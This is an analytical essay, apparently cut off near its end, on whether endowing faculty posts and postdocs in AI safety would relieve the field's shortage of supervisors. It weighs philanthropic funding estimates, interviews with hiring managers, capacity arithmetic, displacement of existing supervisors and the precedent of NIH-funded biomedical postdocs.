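# Faculty posts and postdocs in AI safety as a remedy for the shortage of supervisors

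## What absorptive capacity means for people and for money

AI safety is research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people, most of them early in their careers, have trained for it in the past few years, and by 2026 a group of newly rich donors was preparing to spend far more on it than anyone had before. The field has few senior researchers who can supervise these newcomers. One proposed remedy is to pay for university posts, both permanent professorships and the fixed-term research jobs known as postdocs, instead of more short training programmes. This proposal assumes that supervisors are scarce and that university posts would supply more of them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because universities could be a poor place to find supervisors even if supervisors are very scarce.

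The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, has offered postdocs for research on existential risk from AI, with a stipend of $80,000 a year (*Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*). It took no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsidered the programme's direction. According to Harvard's notice for prospective applicants, *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, each candidate must also find a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support the work. If every suitable professor already has a full group and declines, the post is not created, even with a trained applicant and a willing funder. Hiring managers and funders described the same limit inside whole organisations when MATS Research, which runs short mentored fellowships, interviewed them in late 2025.

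People in the field call this a problem of absorptive capacity. The term comes from business studies, where Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) used it for a firm's ability to recognise valuable new information, take it in and make commercial use of it. In AI safety it means how many new people, or how much new money, the field can use well in a given period.

A field's room for more people can differ from its room for more money. Room for people depends heavily on supervision capacity, the number of junior researchers whom the existing senior ones can guide well at one time. Room for money depends on what there is to buy. A laboratory can spend $10 million on computing without taking on a new researcher, while a professor with one free place in her group can take on a student for a tiny fraction of that sum. The claim that the field "can't absorb any more" is therefore unclear unless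 it specifies people or money.

### The posts a donor can pay for

A donor who wants to make room for more people can fund several kinds of post. Practice varies between countries and universities, but the usual pattern at American research universities is shown below, with short fellowships outside universities for comparison.

| Post | Length | Who appoints | May the holder supervise PhD students? |
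|---|---|---|---|
| Short fellowship | Weeks to months | The programme's staff and its mentors | No |
| Postdoc | Usually one to three years | A principal investigator, or a funder with the host's agreement | Rarely as formal supervisor, though many help students day to day |
| Soft-money research post | As long as the grants last | The head of a group or centre, with the university's approval | Depends on the university; often only jointly with a professor |
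| Faculty line | Several years' probation, then open-ended if the university grants tenure | The department, with approval from above | Yes |
| Endowed chair | The fund is usually permanent; holders come and go | The university, usually on the department's advice | Yes |

A principal investigator is the researcher who leads an academic group, raises its money and supervises its members. Soft money is grant income that pays a salary only while the grant lasts. A faculty line is a budgeted professorial position that a university commits to fill, and usually to refill when it becomes vacant. An endowed chair is a professorship funded by the yearly income from an invested gift. A university can use an endowed chair to fund a new faculty line or give the chair to a professor it already employs. Giving it to an existing professor brings the university income and the professor a title, but doesn't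 add a supervisor.

The length of a supervisor's appointment matters because students take years to train. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover five years of tuition, which is a fair guide to how long a student needs a supervisor. A postdoc on a two-year contract will leave before a new student is halfway through. A researcher whose salary depends on grants might stay long enough but cannot promise to.

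One of the shorter programmes, Pivotal Research's summer 2026 fellowship in London, lasted nine weeks, with up to six more months of support for strong projects. Its mentors came from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and similar organisations. A programme like this uses the time of supervisors who already have jobs elsewhere. It adds no new supervisors when it opens, though some of its fellows may become supervisors years later.

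Donors have less control over who gets a professorship than over who gets a fellowship, though professors have the clearest right to supervise. The funder of a fellowship can pick the fellow or the people who make the selection. The donor of a professorship can usually name the subject but must leave the choice of professor to a department, whose members may have their own view of what good work in that subject looks like.

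### How much money, and how much of it the field could use

Absorptive capacity became a pressing topic among funders in 2026 because of a rough estimate published in May by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up three pools of wealth from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $220 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which comes to about $90 billion if they together own 13% of a $900 billion company. Ransohoff added $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, whose gifts the company matches. The total is about $370 billion. If the donors spend a tenth of it each year, they will spend $37 billion annually, and with higher valuations and faster spending the figure approaches $100 billion.

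The estimate is weakest on the rate of spending. In Asterisk's July discussion, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who heads the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, found the figures reasonable as orders of magnitude but highly uncertain, because they depend on the share prices of two volatile companies. The political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave away only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich also thought the estimate might be far too low if donors expect AI to transform the world soon and decide that their money is worth most before then.

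None of this money is for AI safety yet. Ransohoff was writing about philanthropy in general, and she thought American charities, which already take in about $600 billion a year, could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble. She worried about whether there were $50 billion worth of projects that these particular donors would find compelling. On global development, the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) includes a post titled "We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively". But a research field of a few thousand people probably can't absorb as much money as vaccines can.

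Chuzeville (2026) tried to put numbers on that narrower question in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, using a scenario model. The model starts from gross assets and narrows them to the amount the owners can turn into cash, the part of that they pay out in a year, and the share of the payout that goes to AI safety, strictly defined. The core result includes only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($221.5 billion) and the wealth of Anthropic's founders ($78.3 billion). In the base case, both become liquid in 2028, so annual funding for safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays flat. The field can responsibly use $0.92 billion of the 2028 funding, a little over 13%. About $20 billion in unused funding accumulates by the end of 2032, and the field's capacity does not exceed the available money until 2033.

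Chuzeville states that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and that nobody has committed the money. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Changing the founders' assumed stake in Anthropic by one percentage point changes the annual flow by about $326 million, more than his figure of $220 million for the whole field in 2025.

There is also reason to doubt Chuzeville's ceiling of $0.92 billion for the entire field in 2028. Coefficient Giving alone expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor in 2026. It may count more as AI work than Chuzeville counts as strict safety, which could explain some of the difference, but the ceiling still looks low.

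His capacity estimates for later years, by contrast, look generous. They reach $14.86 billion a year by 2035, sixteen times the 2028 figure, which means growth of almost 50% a year for seven years. If much of that money is to pay for research staff, the number of people able to supervise them has to grow at a similar pace, or each supervisor has to guide far more juniors than now. It is plausible that money could arrive faster than the field can use it, as in the model, but nobody knows how large the gap would be.

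Universities came up in the *Asterisk* discussion as one place to put the surplus. Reich said they could absorb $100 million or $1 billion relatively quickly, and suggested that donors with a few billion to spare start new ones. The magazine's editor, Clara Collier, doubted the second idea because student numbers are falling and small experimental colleges are struggling. Reich's first claim is safer, but it only concerns how quickly universities can take in money. An endowed chair adds room for people only once someone suitable fills it and starts taking students.

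### The dispute over grantmakers

Some funders think the bottleneck is their own shortage of grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May that tens of billions of dollars were waiting on a tiny number of people able to find and vet projects (lukeprog 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). He estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, so each unfilled position leaves millions unspent for another year.

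The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to reconcile with what he saw. He could name five organisations, including MATS and the AI evaluator METR, that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, uses temporary grantmakers (Alexander has been one) who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions in funding. He argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this method if it works, and that the fund is doing harm and ought to stop if it doesn't.

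In reply, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving. Its next project may be worthwhile but fall below the funder's bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when nobody had time to reassess it, or it may be waiting in the queue. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving could close the gap only in the last two cases. His better argument was that much of the new staff's time would go into what he calls active grantmaking, which means deciding what the field lacks, designing a project to supply it and finding a founder. That takes far more hours per dollar than answering applications.

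Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether the field is short of grantmakers. He estimated that it has about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has around ten people, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio should instead count the people who *would* work on safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced. He suggested that if money is plentiful and good projects are few, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

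Aaron Scher pointed out in a July comment that if the field has plenty of money and few strong applicants, as he believed, extra grantmakers are worth hiring only if active grantmaking works. He had not seen strong enough evidence that it does. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" with it so far, but that is a funder's judgement of its own work and much weaker evidence than Scher wanted. The case for more grantmakers is decent where renewals are stuck in a queue, but unproven where the job is to help start new organisations.

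### Two limits with different remedies

Even if Muehlhauser is entirely right, having more grantmakers would not necessarily provide a supervisor for the postdoc applicant whom every professor turned down. Mentorship and money are separate requirements, and MATS once imposed both. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, scholars who wanted to continue after the main programme needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, generally from one of two grantmakers. A scholar with only the endorsement or only the funding could still be turned down. Of 50 applicants, 36 were accepted.

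A crude formula makes the same point. Let N be the number of new researchers the field can take on in a year:

N = min(F / c, g × k, s × m)

Here F is the money available, c is the cost of one researcher, g is the number of grantmakers, k is the number of posts each grantmaker can assess, s is the number of supervisors, and m is the number of free places each supervisor has. Suppose there is money for 200 researchers, the grantmakers can assess 120 posts, and 20 supervisors have four free places each. Then N is 80. Doubling the number of grantmakers would leave N at 80, but adding five supervisors would raise it to 100. If the supervisors had 200 free places between them, the number of posts the grantmakers could assess would limit N, and hiring more grantmakers would raise it at once.

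A shortage of grantmakers and a shortage of supervisors need different remedies. A funder short of grantmakers can hire more, borrow temporary evaluators as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, or investigate less and accept more mistakes. It could do most of this within a year, but none of it would give senior researchers more time to supervise. To fix a shortage of supervisors, the field has to bring in people who can already supervise, train new supervisors, or let each current supervisor take on more juniors.

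The two limits are related. Grantmakers with time to search can sometimes find a founder or senior researcher whom nobody in the field knew, and Muehlhauser says that much of his team's success has come this way. Funders also seem to share the problem of the researchers they fund, with many junior candidates and too few people to manage them. Coefficient Giving hires people straight out of university as grantmakers, but Muehlhauser says it can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. According to a rejection email that one applicant posted in June, the advertised roles drew over 1,500 applications.

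University posts are one way to raise s, the number of supervisors. Hiring research managers looks cheaper and would raise m instead. Research managers coach researchers and keep their projects moving without setting the research agenda, so they could take over part of a supervisor's work and leave the senior researcher to judge the science. But they are scarce too. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told 80,000 Hours (*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, 2026) that these jobs are hard to fill because they require some familiarity with safety research, management experience and strong people skills.

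## The evidence that supervisors are the scarce resource

The case for university posts starts with the claim that training more juniors adds few researchers to the field as long as senior researchers have no time to supervise them. Most of the extra graduates of short programmes would then compete for the same places. If the claim is false, a donor who wants more researchers could instead pay for more short programmes, which are much quicker to start than professorships.

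### What employers told MATS

Most of the evidence comes from interviews that John Teichman held for MATS in late 2025 with 23 people, mainly team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. MATS chose the interviewees' organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Fewer of the interviews were about governance than about technical research. Teichman presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and he rarely says how many interviewees made a given point.

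In the interviewees' account, employers whose senior researchers have no time left can't spend months teaching a newcomer, so they hire people who need almost no supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. They also need to avoid bad hires, so they rely heavily on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate, and give less weight to interviews or even publications. As a result, juniors who might have become good with a year of guidance aren't hired and don't get that guidance.

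Short fellowships are still useful because they let a mentor watch someone work for months and then vouch for them, which helps employers fill the places they have with better candidates.

Teichman also found cases that a shortage of supervisors doesn't explain. Some large employers clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them. The leading AI companies also use their own engineering staff to fill many of their production jobs, which involve building safety measures into working products. The interviewees said nobody can learn this work outside such a company. More supervisors elsewhere would not help with either problem.

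### Managers or research leaders

Earlier interviews gave a different picture of the shortage. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 interviews that MATS held in the winter and spring of that year. They checked a common claim that the field's main bottleneck was research leadership and found it only partly accurate, because it applied mostly to mid-sized organisations. Even there, people skills often mattered more than deep research insight.

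"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" sorts researchers into three types. Connectors open up new lines of research, Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Small organisations and safety teams at AI companies mostly wanted Iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few organisations wanted another Connector, since the founder of a typical small organisation already was one.

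A professor acts as a Connector when choosing what the group works on and as an Amplifier when running it. In 2024 the field was short of Amplifiers, while many inexperienced people hoped to become Connectors. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, commented that management was the most important role the team was hiring for and would probably limit its growth. MATS replied that each manager allows a team to hire five to ten more people.

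In late 2025 employers still mainly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experimental work. The evidence of demand for people who can set a research agenda, the skill professorships tend to select for, therefore comes more from a forecast than from current hiring. There is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs, and when a reader asked how well that year's findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked.

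Research managers were still hard to find in January 2026, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, noted that good research managers need not be great researchers, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. In MATS's job description for a *Senior Research Manager*, the holder starts by leading three or four research managers, and the sub-team supports roughly 20 to 64 scholars, or 5 to 21 per manager. The scholars also have research mentors, so the managers help with supervision but don't replace it.

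### How many independent witnesses there are

Much of this evidence comes from the same few people. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the source for the January article by 80,000 Hours, also helped to produce both interview studies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, concludes that the field has plenty of junior people but too few senior people to mentor them. But its author, who had been in the field for four months, warns that everything outside the section on grantmakers relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. The agreement between these sources therefore shouldn't add much confidence that supervisors are the scarce resource.

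MATS also has a stake in the answer, because it trains juniors and its 2025 report ends by asking for donations. It benefits if donors believe that fellowships are vital to hiring, but loses if they conclude that additional fellows would have nowhere to go.

*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the course provider BlueDot, offers some support from outside MATS. BlueDot spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications, who had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". This fits the MATS account, but nearly every small employer would like such people, even one with supervisors to spare. BlueDot does not link the preference to a lack of supervision.

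Job advertisements also favour senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count is anonymous and small, it includes directors and chiefs of staff as well as researchers, and it misses jobs that organisations fill through their networks. It also doesn't establish why so few advertised roles are open to juniors.

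80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on replies from 38 people running organisations in the field, lists the hardest people to find as good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know AI. Research supervisors are not on the list. The survey wasn't confined to technical research, and the published summary gives only the common answers, without numbers. Still, the result casts some doubt on the claim that supervisors are the scarce resource for the whole field. They may be the scarce resource for technical research, while policy groups lack something else.

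The record of MATS's own graduates is also some evidence against a shortage of supervisors. MATS says it has trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors over four years, and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. If a lack of supervisors kept most trained juniors out of the field, this figure should be much lower. However, MATS is unusually selective and well known, and some of its fellows would have entered the field without it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026 alone, and suggests that short or remote programmes probably place fewer of their fellows. MATS's results with 446 people over four years are weak evidence of how a group several times larger will fare in a single year.

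The same review reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, although many also reject more than 97% of applicants. The programmes with spare places evidently did not find enough applicants they wanted. Their selection may be too harsh or too random, a concern the review raises, but the number of mentors does not limit entry at that stage.

### The arithmetic of supervision capacity

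An invented example makes the premise easier to examine. Suppose 100 supervisors each guide four people at a time, and each person needs guidance for two years. There are 400 places, and half of them come free each year, so the field can take 200 entrants a year. In general:

E = S × p / d

Here E is the number of entrants a year, S is the number of supervisors, p is the number of places each supervisor has, and d is the number of years an entrant occupies a place. If the training programmes produce 400 graduates a year instead of 200, E is still 200. Employers may get better entrants because they have more people to choose from, but the other 200 graduates must wait or leave.

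Ten more professors with six student places each would add 60 places. If students stay for four years, a quarter of those places come free each year, making room for 15 more entrants.

| Illustrative case | Places | Entrants a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 supervisors, 4 places each, 2-year stays | 400 | 200 |
| The same, with 400 trained graduates a year | 400 | 200 |
| Ten professors added, 6 places each, 4-year stays | 460 | 215 |
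| No professors added, but 5 places per supervisor | 500 | 250 |
| No professors added, but 10 places per supervisor | 1,000 | 500 |

The ten professors add 15% to the number of places but only 7.5% to the yearly intake, because each of their students stays twice as long. Those students also get twice as much guidance, which the intake figure doesn't measure. Even so, if every existing supervisor took on one more person, the yearly intake would rise by 50, more than three times the increase from the ten professors.

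The answer depends heavily on p, and four may be too low. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and that he believed one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 reports. With ten places per supervisor, the 100 supervisors in the example could take all 400 graduates and have places left over. But managing 18 capable colleagues is easier than teaching 18 beginners. Kidd described these flat teams as a problem, since they need recruits who can quickly become managers or research leads. Four is only a guess, though a reasonable one for beginners, and the value of S is just as uncertain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a reliable headcount of the field among the figures that nobody has published.

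### Supervisors who come up through the ranks

The formula treats S as fixed, but juniors can become supervisors. Founders of new safety organisations have long argued that the real problem is that existing employers grow too slowly to hire the good people who apply. On this view, people learn to mentor by doing it, and many fairly junior researchers would mentor well enough if they had a team. Other capable mentors work at large companies that give them little reason to take on newcomers. The founders' preferred remedy is to start more organisations.

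Suppose one in ten entrants in the example becomes a supervisor after two years. The field then gains 20 supervisors a year, and each year's group makes room for 40 more entrants a year, well over twice what the ten professors provide. If only one in a hundred does, the field gains two supervisors and room for four more entrants a year. Neither MATS study reports this fraction, although it matters more than almost anything else in the calculation. If it is high, training more juniors now will produce supervisors later, and the premise holds only for the next few years.

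The complaint about slow growth seems out of date for at least some employers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, was doubling. A team that triples in a year has two newcomers for every established member, so rapid growth can itself cause a shortage of supervisors. Employers then mainly have to judge whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and Kidd said many people who retrain for the field are not.

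### Automation and senior judgement

The interviewees in the 2025 study expected AI to make the shortage worse. They told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because seniors can spot and correct a badly designed program, while juniors often accept what the tool produces and someone has to rewrite it later. Within two to five years, the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance.

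Two experiments from 2026 suggest that this is half right. The first, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had firm preferences. It estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though it reached 69% on pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. The sample is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The test also treats human preferences as correct, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them. Still, this is some evidence that experienced people remain better than models at judging which project to pursue.

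The second experiment tested how well models and people choose experiments once the problem is set. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts direct the same coding agent on eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. Unlike much safety research, the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback. Within those limits, the best model is already better than the experts at choosing experiments, which is part of a senior researcher's job.

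A supervisor helps juniors choose problems and design experiments. If AI takes over much of the experiment design, each supervisor could guide more people, so p would rise and the shortage would ease. The same systems would also do much of the work that employers now hire juniors to do. The field would then need senior people more for their own research decisions than for their teaching. A donor who believes this still has a reason to pay for senior researchers, but that reason is not a shortage of supervisors for trained juniors.

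Anthropic is already hiring on a similar forecast. In November 2026 it invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for paid residencies of six weeks to six months, at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. Applicants need no background in machine learning. Anthropic reasons that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve, and that senior people in other quantitative fields can often do both already.

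### From the shortage to a remedy

The 2025 MATS report opens with the shortage of supervisors, but none of its proposals would directly add one. It proposes longer assessments of candidates, four-week work trials, standard written evaluations from mentors, practice on large codebases, placements in policy institutions and a broader education in strategy. These measures would help employers choose juniors, or help juniors prepare. The report does not recommend university posts, but this is only weak evidence against them, because Teichman was asking how programmes like MATS could prepare candidates better. Still, anyone who cites his interviews in support of faculty posts is drawing a conclusion that he did not draw.

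One of his findings makes that step harder. Employers told him that ordinary academic references are nearly useless because every professor calls their students brilliant, but that they greatly value an evaluation from a safety researcher they know. A student whose professor is from outside the field could spend four years in one of the new places and still lack the reference that gets people hired.

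## Whether university posts would supply and keep supervisors

Universities employ many experienced researchers, expect them to train PhD students, and can give them contracts long enough to cover a whole PhD. More university posts could therefore ease a shortage of supervisors, but only if the new professors could teach safety research, weren't already teaching it elsewhere, and stayed in their posts.

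Gleave, Ortega and McGowan make the fullest argument for academic training in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). They want more research leads, people who can come up with ideas, pick the best and supervise juniors working on them. Learning to do this takes about five years, and a mentor speeds it up. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell at once how promising it is, so a student with a good mentor gets feedback every week instead of twice a year. They think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. They also argue that professors in top departments are as experienced as senior team leads at the best industry labs, while the staff of safety non-profits are often fairly junior. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a PhD is also much more stable than a string of short grants.

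This is advice to students about existing places. It supports paying for new professorships only if good places are scarce, which is a separate claim.

David Krueger, who had recently taken a tenure-track post at Cambridge, made a more direct case in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021). He guessed that an academic can produce about ten new researchers in five years, against about three for someone in industry, and that the gap compounds as those researchers train others. One reader replied that good research draws in more people than mentoring does, because it opens up problems to work on, and that ordinary PhD programmes can supply the mentoring. If so, students interested in safety don't always need a safety professor, and the field can draw on supervisors beyond its own senior staff.

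Few people have explicitly proposed new senior posts. In the older *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a researcher at the open research group EleutherAI suggested endowing more PhD programmes if advanced AI was still far off. Another interviewee, who helped to run an introductory safety course, thought that turning more professors into safety researchers would be very valuable but extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Both opinions come from a sample that the interviewer describes as far from random. *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* asks what grantmakers could pay for, and the nearest precedent its author knew of was a $5,000 grant for an event at an AI conference. Nobody appears to have published a plan for new professorships that specifies numbers, universities and likely candidates.

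### Whether the professors would teach safety research

Gleave and colleagues accept that a professor can be an excellent scientist and know little about AI safety. In their view, a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but very little about judging whether the result would matter for safety. They advise students to learn that elsewhere, at safety conferences, shared offices or internships. The people who can teach it there are the busy safety researchers who are already in short supply, but an occasional conversation about whether a project matters takes less of their time than weekly supervision.

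A commenter on the same post argued more harshly that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes even reward fraud, so almost any other job is better preparation than a PhD under a poor adviser. Gleave agreed that some research groups are like this and that students should avoid them. But he thought even students of mediocre advisers learn habits, such as comparing results with a baseline and reporting confidence intervals, that he often finds missing in work by safety researchers without that training. He admitted that these students may turn out well because universities select them carefully.

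In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety outside universities, predicted that a university with an endowed professorship in the subject would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to the press releases. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He was more open to funding a named professor's project, which a funder can compare with projects elsewhere. In the previous section's invented example, if he is right about five of the ten professors, the ten would add 30 places for safety students instead of 60.

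Even a professor who cares about safety has to publish. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) explained that the main AI conferences mostly want papers that demonstrate a working method or use theory to explain a known phenomenon. Students and advisers both need such papers, so he expected them to favour near-term problems over risks from systems that don't exist yet. Defenders of academia reply that pressure to define a problem and show progress is healthy. Byrnes doubted that universities are better at well-defined problems, noting that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in working out the mechanisms inside a model. A defender of academia answered that universities had produced most of the important advances in the wider field of explaining AI models, such as SHAP and LIME, two popular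 tools for explaining a model's predictions.

The publication objection is weaker now than in 2023, because researchers can study in current models many behaviours that were then hypothetical. It still holds for topics with no accepted way to measure success. There is a little evidence that professors change direction without a special post. The PhD student in Amsterdam who wrote the 2023 piece knew one academic there who wanted to design a course on supervising very capable AI systems, and four others who were starting to read about the risks.

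### When the new professor was already a supervisor

The obvious candidates for a safety professorship already supervise safety researchers at a company or non-profit. If one of them accepts, the university gains a supervisor but the old team loses one, a loss called displacement.

In the example, 100 supervisors each guide four people for two years, and ten new professors add six student places each. If all ten come from among the 100, their old teams lose 40 places, so the net gain is 20 places, not 60. But their combined yearly intake falls from 20 people to 15, because each student stays for four years instead of two.

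| How many of the ten professors already supervised four people | Change in places | Change in entrants a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | +60 | +15 |
| Five | +40 | +5 |
| All ten | +20 | −5 |

The intake rises only if seven or fewer of the ten were already supervising. A donor who cares most about thorough training might still accept full displacement, since total guidance goes up. Accepting it would be a mistake for a donor who wants to clear the backlog of junior applicants.

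Krueger's guesses give a much better result. If a supervisor in industry produces three researchers in five years, ten supervisors who leave would give up six new researchers a year and produce 20 a year as professors. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and whether the idea works depends on which set is closer to the truth. The loss is also smaller if the old employer promotes someone to take over the team.

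There is no displacement if the post goes to someone who is ready to supervise but has no group yet. Such people probably exist, because tenure-track jobs are hard to get. Krueger was prepared to move anywhere in the world for one, and would have reconsidered academia only if no university in roughly the top 100 had wanted him. A new faculty post would give someone in that position a group sooner.

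### Keeping professors in universities

AI companies can outbid universities for researchers. According to the blog The Counterfactual, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have drawn leading researchers out of academia with offers of up to five times their university salaries. Money is only part of the attraction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that people interested in safety were already going to companies like DeepMind in the early 2010s for more resources, research time and prestige.

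A donor can top up a professor's salary more easily than supply a company's computing power or unreleased models. When a reader raised this problem for research on language models, Krueger suggested partnering with companies and lobbying for government money. He was also more optimistic than most about small, artificial test problems. But he valued tenure for its job security and for the freedom to criticise AI companies, a freedom their employees largely lack. Professors who share those priorities will be harder to hire away.

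If a professor leaves, the university can usually refill the post, but the students still lose their supervisor. If one professor in ten leaves each year, a new student has about a 66% chance of keeping the same supervisor for four years. If one in twenty leaves, the chance is about 81%. A professor who joins a company's safety team may go on supervising there, so the field would keep the supervisor but lose the student places.

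Roger Grosse is a middle case. He is an associate professor of computer science at Toronto, holds a chair in technology and society, and belongs to Anthropic's alignment team, dividing his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). If a professor with a split post like this took half the usual number of students, the post would supply three places in the example instead of six. Those students might also get contacts and research problems that a full-time professor couldn't offer. For a donor, a very good supervisor working half-time could be better than a full-time professor who knows little about the subject.

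### Why postdocs alone may lengthen the queue

Postdocs are cheaper and faster to create than professorships, but few can formally supervise PhD students, and each takes up some of a mentor's time. The hope is that they become supervisors later, which depends on whether there are jobs for them.

When there are too few faculty posts, researchers can remain postdocs for longer, as happened in US biomedical research. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared the periods before and after the increase, using national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 that covered 3,669 postdocs in all. Postdocs stayed in their posts longer after the increase, with no significant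 change in how much they published or presented at conferences.

The results differed by citizenship. US citizens stayed longer but did not publish more, while foreign researchers with permanent residency published more papers without staying significantly longer. The study can't separate the effect of the budget from other changes in those years, including in the job market, so it is only moderate evidence that the budget lengthened the wait.

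The extra money also attracted more applicants. Hur and colleagues report that NIH awards rose from 7,080 to 10,393 a year, but applications rose almost as fast, and the success rate stayed at about 30%. Universities admitted 23% more PhD students in biomedical fields over five years. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) notes that the number of postdocs rose but the number of permanent faculty posts did not. Among holders of an elite NIH fellowship who started in 1992–1994, only 27% had a tenured or tenure-track job eight years later. Most of those eight years came before the new money arrived, so the doubling didn't create the shortage of permanent posts. In the biological sciences, the number of full-time faculty fell between 1981 and 2006 while the number of postdocs grew, according to *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*.

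If 20 people a year start two-year postdocs, 40 are in the queue for professorships at any time. Funding a third year for each raises that to 60 without creating any professorships.

Professors can also lengthen the queue by training more researchers than are needed to replace them. In *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, Bourne (2013) blames a system in which students and postdocs do most of the laboratory work under relatively few principal investigators. In Bourne's example, a professor graduates 1.5 students a year, or 45 over a 30-year career, but needs only one successor. *The writing on the wall*, also by Bourne, adds that universities used the growing NIH budget to hire more investigators and made their salaries depend more on NIH grants. When the growth stopped, there were too many researchers for the money. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* reports that success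 rates for NIH grants fell to historic lows between 2003 and 2013. A surge of AI donations could likewise leave safety research with more researchers than it can fund if it paid for posts that needed another surge to continue.

Most biomedical postdocs wanted tenure-track jobs and only about a fifth got one, but safety postdocs can also go to companies and non-profits, which told MATS they wanted experienced people. Some postdocs already help supervise students. Hur and colleagues also cite research in which up to three years of postdoctoral work improved the chance of a prestigious academic career. The biomedical record is a good reason to fund postdocs together with permanent posts or with employers ready to hire, but it gives little reason to stop funding them.

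### The years before a new post helps

Suppose a donor and a university agree on a new professorship in early 2027. The department advertises that autumn, the professor starts in autumn 2028, and the first students arrive in autumn 2029. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* puts a PhD at six years and tenure at another six to eight. The first students would graduate in 2035, at about the time the university decides whether to keep their supervisor, though they would start doing useful research in about 2030.

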